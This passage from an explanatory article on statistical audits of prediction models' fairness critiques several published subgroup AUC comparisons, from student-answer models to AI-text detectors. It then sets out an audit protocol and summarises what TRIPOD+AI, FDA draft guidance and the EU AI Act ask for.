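The scheme works poorly for the simulation that motivated its last row. With the ideal split, true risks in the middle group range only from about 0.28 to 0.72, and the variance of their log odds is less than a tenth of that in the other group. If the score is calibrated, its observed and expected AUCs are equal. The middle group therefore meets neither numerical criterion in the last row and looks more like a group with a narrow range of risk. The first and last rows also have the same numerical criteria but different remedies.

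### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

A search can also look for groups that no recorded characteristic describes. Bissoto and colleagues did this for their enlarged-heart model, using 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained the model on 80% of the images. A clustering algorithm then sorted another 10% into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and visual features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, but not the true labels. They assigned the last 10%, 22,281 images, to the same groups and tested each group on those images, with a Bonferroni correction.

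On these separate images, accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups, specificity in 10, and sensitivity in 7. The researchers counted only one group in which the AUC differed significantly.

In that group, the AUC was 0.67, the sensitivity 0.98 and the specificity 0.02. The group stood out mainly because the model labelled almost every image in it positive, which by itself pushes sensitivity towards 1 and specificity towards 0. The clustering had used the model's predictions, so it had grouped images with high scores together, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower the AUC. Using separate test data protects against finding weak subgroups by chance, but it cannot remove an effect caused by how the groups were defined.

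The count of one may be too low, because another group had an AUC of 0.79 ± 0.02, about six standard errors below the AUC of 0.86 for all test images.

Bissoto and colleagues also checked the method by adding two artificial marks to images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. It separated all four combinations of the marks. In the real data, one weak group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 70.0% to 73.2% on images labelled for pacemakers. Only 200 test images had these labels, so each figure has a standard error of at least 3 percentage points, and the improvement could be due to chance.

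## Judging published audits and reporting a new one

Many published audits give an AUC for each group without testing whether the AUCs differ, so readers have to work out how much the data show. The table covers four audits from 2026. Dang and colleagues compared students eligible for free school meals with other students, using four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, compared age groups for models that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Khatibi, in *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning*, compared age groups for a model that predicts death within five years in breast cancer patients. Surana, in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, compared online comments that mention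 different identities.

| Audit | Groups | Cases in the smallest group | AUC by group (95% interval) | Test of the AUC difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Eligible for free school meals or not | About 134,000 correct answers from 1,702 students | 0.018 to 0.023 lower for eligible students | Permutation of the ABROCA, corrected for 44 tests |
| Franco and colleagues, support vector machine | Ages 0–40, 41–60, over 60 | Perhaps 14 (estimate) | 0.53, 0.84, 0.79 (no intervals) | None |
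| Khatibi | Ages 40–50, 50–60, 60–70, 70 and over | 11 deaths | 0.97 (0.92–1.00), 0.97 (0.93–1.00), 0.96 (0.90–0.99), 0.98 (0.94–1.00) | None |
| Surana | Eight identities | Under 50 toxic comments | 0.76 to 0.93 (no intervals) | None |

### A small gap with strong evidence

The free-school-meals result is the best supported of the four. ABROCA was 0.018 for three of the models and 0.023 for the fourth, and none of the 200 permutations reached those values. The data support the conclusion that these models predict poorer students' answers slightly less well. The result covers only the 29% of students whose eligibility was on record.

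Dang and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model, AKT, is the most biased, and that its accuracy comes partly to the detriment of disadvantaged students. AKT's ABROCA was 0.005 higher than that of DKT, an older model (95% interval 0.0025 to 0.0068), but its overall AUC was 0.042 higher. Since the gap grew by only 0.005, AKT probably ranks poorer students' answers better than DKT does. Returning to DKT, which the researchers list among the realistic remedies, would narrow the gap but probably make predictions worse for both groups.

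In their second dataset, from the Open University, the results depended on the cut-off used to define success. The researchers counted an assessment as a success if the student scored at least 70, because almost everyone reached the official pass mark of 40. With this cut-off, the difference between men and women was significant for all four models before correction for multiple tests. It was significant for none at a cut-off of 60, and for all four again at 40. The difference between students from poorer and middling areas was significant at 40 but not at 70. The evidence of a gender gap is therefore much weaker than the evidence of a gap by free-school-meal eligibility.

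### Too few cases to show that groups are alike

Khatibi concludes that the breast cancer model has no major age-related performance bias. The four AUCs are similar, but the group aged 40 to 50 had only 63 patients and 11 deaths. Based on the published intervals, the difference in AUC between this group and patients aged 60 to 70 could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.07. At a risk threshold of 20%, the model flagged all 11 patients who died, but with so few deaths the true sensitivity could be as low as 72%.

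The age table also omits 23 of the 380 test patients, presumably those under 40. The paper attributes the overall AUC of 0.967 to a Cox regression in one place and to boosted decision trees in another, so it is unclear which model the age results describe.

The calibration results are more worrying. The calibration slope should be 1, but it was between 0.23 and 0.35 in every age group, although the paper says that no subgroup had a severe distortion. A slope well below 1 means that predicted risks are too extreme. With the overall slope and intercept, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of about 63%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 22%. The recalibration method can output risks of exactly 0 or 1, and a few such values may have exaggerated the miscalibration.

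*AI prediction models based on time-lapse imaging for good embryos* (Maekawa, Kiritani and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use videos of embryos and the mother's age to predict pregnancy and normal chromosomes. A doctor usually chooses between embryos from one woman, so the mother's age is the same for each and cannot help with the choice. The pregnancy model's AUC was 0.717 in the internal test set and 0.746 at another centre, but both figures include pairs of embryos from women of different ages.

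The researchers therefore calculated AUCs within age groups and compared them with those of a model that used age alone. They conclude that the videos add information beyond age. This is plausible, but they describe the intervals as wide, and an age-only model can barely beat chance when everyone is nearly the same age. The data are too sparse to show whether the models work equally well at all ages, which is also why the researchers did not check calibration by age. An age-adjusted AUC would have answered their main question with one estimate from the whole test set.

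### Large gaps without intervals

In the chest X-ray audit, the four models that Franco and colleagues trained had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.65 in patients aged up to 40, and 0.79 to 0.85 in the older groups. Two of the four were quantum models simulated on ordinary computers. The paper gives standard deviations for the overall AUCs across five random splits of the data, but no confidence intervals for the subgroups.

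The overall AUCs had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across splits, which allows a rough estimate of how uncertain the subgroup results are. If this variation came only from the choice of test images, each test set contained about 250 images. The published disease rates imply that the youngest and smallest group made up at most a fifth of each test set, or about 50 patients, 14 of them with the disease. For the support vector machine, the gap of 0.31 between the youngest and middle groups would then be almost three standard errors.

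The paper's cautious claim that discrimination "may be substantially weaker" in young patients is therefore fair. EVA-X, a larger comparison model, had an AUC of 0.945 in the same age group, which suggests that these patients' X-rays are not inherently hard to classify.

Franco and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps, and they set a useful condition in advance. They would accept a change to the training only if it narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups and lowered the overall AUC by no more than 0.02. In a second experiment, on skin lesions, one change reduced the gap to 0.011, the smallest of all, but failed the condition because it lowered the overall AUC from 0.737 to 0.695. The researchers say that the 0.02 margin is no smaller than the variation between runs, but their tables show standard deviations of about 0.03 for X-rays and 0.05 for skin lesions. Chance differences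 between splits could therefore easily decide whether a change passes.

The toxicity audit contains stronger evidence of unequal AUCs than its author uses. The AUC was 0.763 for comments that mention white people and 0.933 for those that mention Christians. The published counts and percentages imply about 93 toxic comments in the first group and at least 50 in the second. The gap in AUC is about four standard errors by the Hanley–McNeil formula, and it remains significant after correction for all 28 pairs of identities.

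Surana's main conclusion, that the model is significantly miscalibrated for every identity, is less secure. It relies on the average absolute gap between predicted and observed frequencies in 15 bins. This measure has a small-sample bias similar to ABROCA's, so a bootstrap interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of miscalibration. Only 83 comments mention Jewish people, compared with 18,217 that mention no identity, and even a perfectly calibrated model could show a gap of several hundredths on so few. Simulating labels from the predicted probabilities, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues do, would show how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

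### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors would be well suited to a comparison of ROC curves by language or dialect, because researchers can generate as many AI texts as they need. One benchmark in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) has 6,000 human and 6,000 AI texts in each language, enough to estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within about 0.01. But the AUC can depend heavily on which model wrote the AI texts. On another benchmark in the same paper, a simple detector had an AUC of 0.78 for texts by GPT-OSS-120B and 0.03 for texts by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. If the mix of generators differs between languages, the AUCs may differ for that reason alone.

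Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors only on Kazakh, using 1,530 human passages and 1,274 AI passages from the main group of generators. One public detector trained on English had an AUC of 0.292 (0.274 to 0.311), so it usually ranked human text as more likely to be AI-written. The other four had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65. These results support the conclusion that such detectors are unsuitable for Kazakh, but without an English test set they do not show how much worse the detectors perform on Kazakh than on English.

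A detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh had an AUC of 0.998, but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages as AI-written, and 24.4% when given only their first 50 words. The threshold was the problem, and changing it reduced the 24.4% to 1.0%. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a detector had the same problem with Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It flagged 46.5% of human texts at the default threshold but none at a threshold that caught 90% of AI texts.

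Some audits of detectors cannot measure discrimination. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, compared essays by native and non-native speakers of Czech and found no systematic bias. All the essays were human-written, so neither group had any cases and an ROC curve was impossible. Their simplest detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of 450 non-native essays and 6.2% of 450 native ones. The difference could be anywhere from about −1 to 6 percentage points, which rules out a very large bias in this comparison. A very large bias is still possible among advanced writers, because with 29 essays in each group the difference could be more than 20 points in either direction.

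### Who uses conditional or adjusted curves

These audits all compare separate groups, and none reports a conditional curve along continuous age or a covariate-adjusted curve. Other machine learning papers do use these methods. *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history* reports an age-adjusted AUC, calculated from the AROC, to show how much age affects a mammogram model's performance. *Toward Informative Representations of Blood‐Based Infrared Spectra via Unsupervised Deep Learning* uses ROC-GLM regression to model how the ROC curve changes as disease progresses.

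### One fitted model or a training method

A hospital that buys a model needs to know how that particular model performs. An ordinary confidence interval is enough for that, but not to support a claim that a type of model or a training method is fair, because training the same model again can give different results.

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) separates these two sources of variation. To show how a method's results vary, the researchers trained a new classifier on each of 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people. They also trained one classifier and recalculated its fairness measures on 10,000 different samples, which shows how precisely a single sample measures one model's fairness.

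Variation between training runs can be larger than sampling error. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six versions of a speech-recognition model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. For Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run. That study measured word errors, and the spread of AUC gaps may be smaller. When Dang and colleagues retrained AKT with three seeds, its ABROCA for free school meals stayed between 0.0231 and 0.0234. On the smaller Open University dataset, the ABROCA for gender moved by up to 0.0034, a larger change than any of their attempts to reduce bias without losing accuracy produced.

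To audit a method, a researcher can train it R times and average the gap. If all the runs share one test set, the variance of the average is roughly

σ²_test + σ²_run / R

where σ_test is the standard error from the choice of test people and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs. With σ_test = 0.020 and σ_run = 0.015, the standard error is 0.025 for one run and 0.021 for five. It can never fall below 0.020, so more runs cannot make up for a small test set.

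Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ_run. If the gaps are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. With ten runs, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times. Changing only the seed also misses the variation from different training data. The fullest check resamples the training data and refits the model each time, which *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes can take a lot of computation.

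Even when the average gap is stable, models with nearly equal accuracy can give the same person conflicting predictions, which *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity.

### A protocol

These steps apply to an audit of one fitted model. An audit of a training method repeats steps 2 to 6 for every run.

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Write down the covariate, the groups or age range, the label, the decision threshold and the largest gap that would be too small to matter. *Same Model, Different People* describes earlier work in which such choices gave a single model very different fairness scores, which would let someone pick a flattering one. If several labels are reasonable, as in the Open University data, name one as primary and report the others too.

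2. **Use new people.** Nobody in the test set should have contributed to training the model, choosing between versions, recalibrating it or setting the threshold. Maekawa and colleagues used validation data to decide which hours of video the pregnancy model would use. The AUC was 0.799 in those data but 0.717 in the internal test set. Setting the threshold also takes enough data. Ozaman calculates that a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, set on 391 passages, could really flag anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

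3. **Count cases and controls in each group.** If people contribute several records, count the people as well. For a continuous covariate, restrict the audit to the range that contains enough of both. If the expected interval is wider than the margin, collect more data or describe the audit as exploratory.

4. **Plot the conditional AUC with a band.** For a few groups, plot each AUC with its interval. For age, resample people and refit the curve each time, including the choice of smoothing. The usual band, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors at each age, is too narrow to cover the whole curve 95% of the time. To widen it, find the largest distance between each bootstrap curve and the original, measured in standard errors. The value that 95% of these distances stay below replaces 1.96.

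5. **Run the planned test.** For separate groups, compare the AUCs or use a permutation test. For age, test whether discrimination is constant. Report the size of the difference and its interval along with the p-value, and compare the interval with the margin from step 1.

6. **Check calibration and error rates.** Report predicted and observed risk, true and false positive rates and predictive values for each group at the planned threshold, all with intervals. The Kazakh detector would have passed an audit that stopped at the AUC.

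7. **Report every group examined.** Include the groups with unremarkable results, and give counts for those too small to analyse. State how many comparisons the correction for multiple testing covers and how many people had no recorded value for the covariate.

For the earlier example with groups A and B, a report would give each group's AUC with its interval, 0.85 (0.81 to 0.89) and 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88), along with the difference between the two AUCs, the interval for that difference, and the margin.

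### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. It also calls for researchers to describe any steps they took to address fairness. It does not require a test of whether performance differs between subgroups. The checklist is a guideline for reporting, so following it does not show that a model works well in every group.

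In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that companies evaluate their devices in relevant subgroups of the intended patients. Its recommendations are nonbinding, so the draft does not require companies to run any particular statistical test. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, the lower of two priority levels.

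The EU AI Act of 2024 legally requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases (Article 10). Under Article 13, the instructions for such a system must describe, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups on which people will use it. The technical documentation must also give its accuracy for those groups. The Act does not prescribe the AUC, set an acceptable gap between groups or require a significance test. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so providers need to check which date applies to their system.

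None of the three sets a minimum number of cases per group. Khatibi's age table, for example, gives the subgroup estimates and intervals that TRIPOD+AI calls for, though one group had only 11 deaths.
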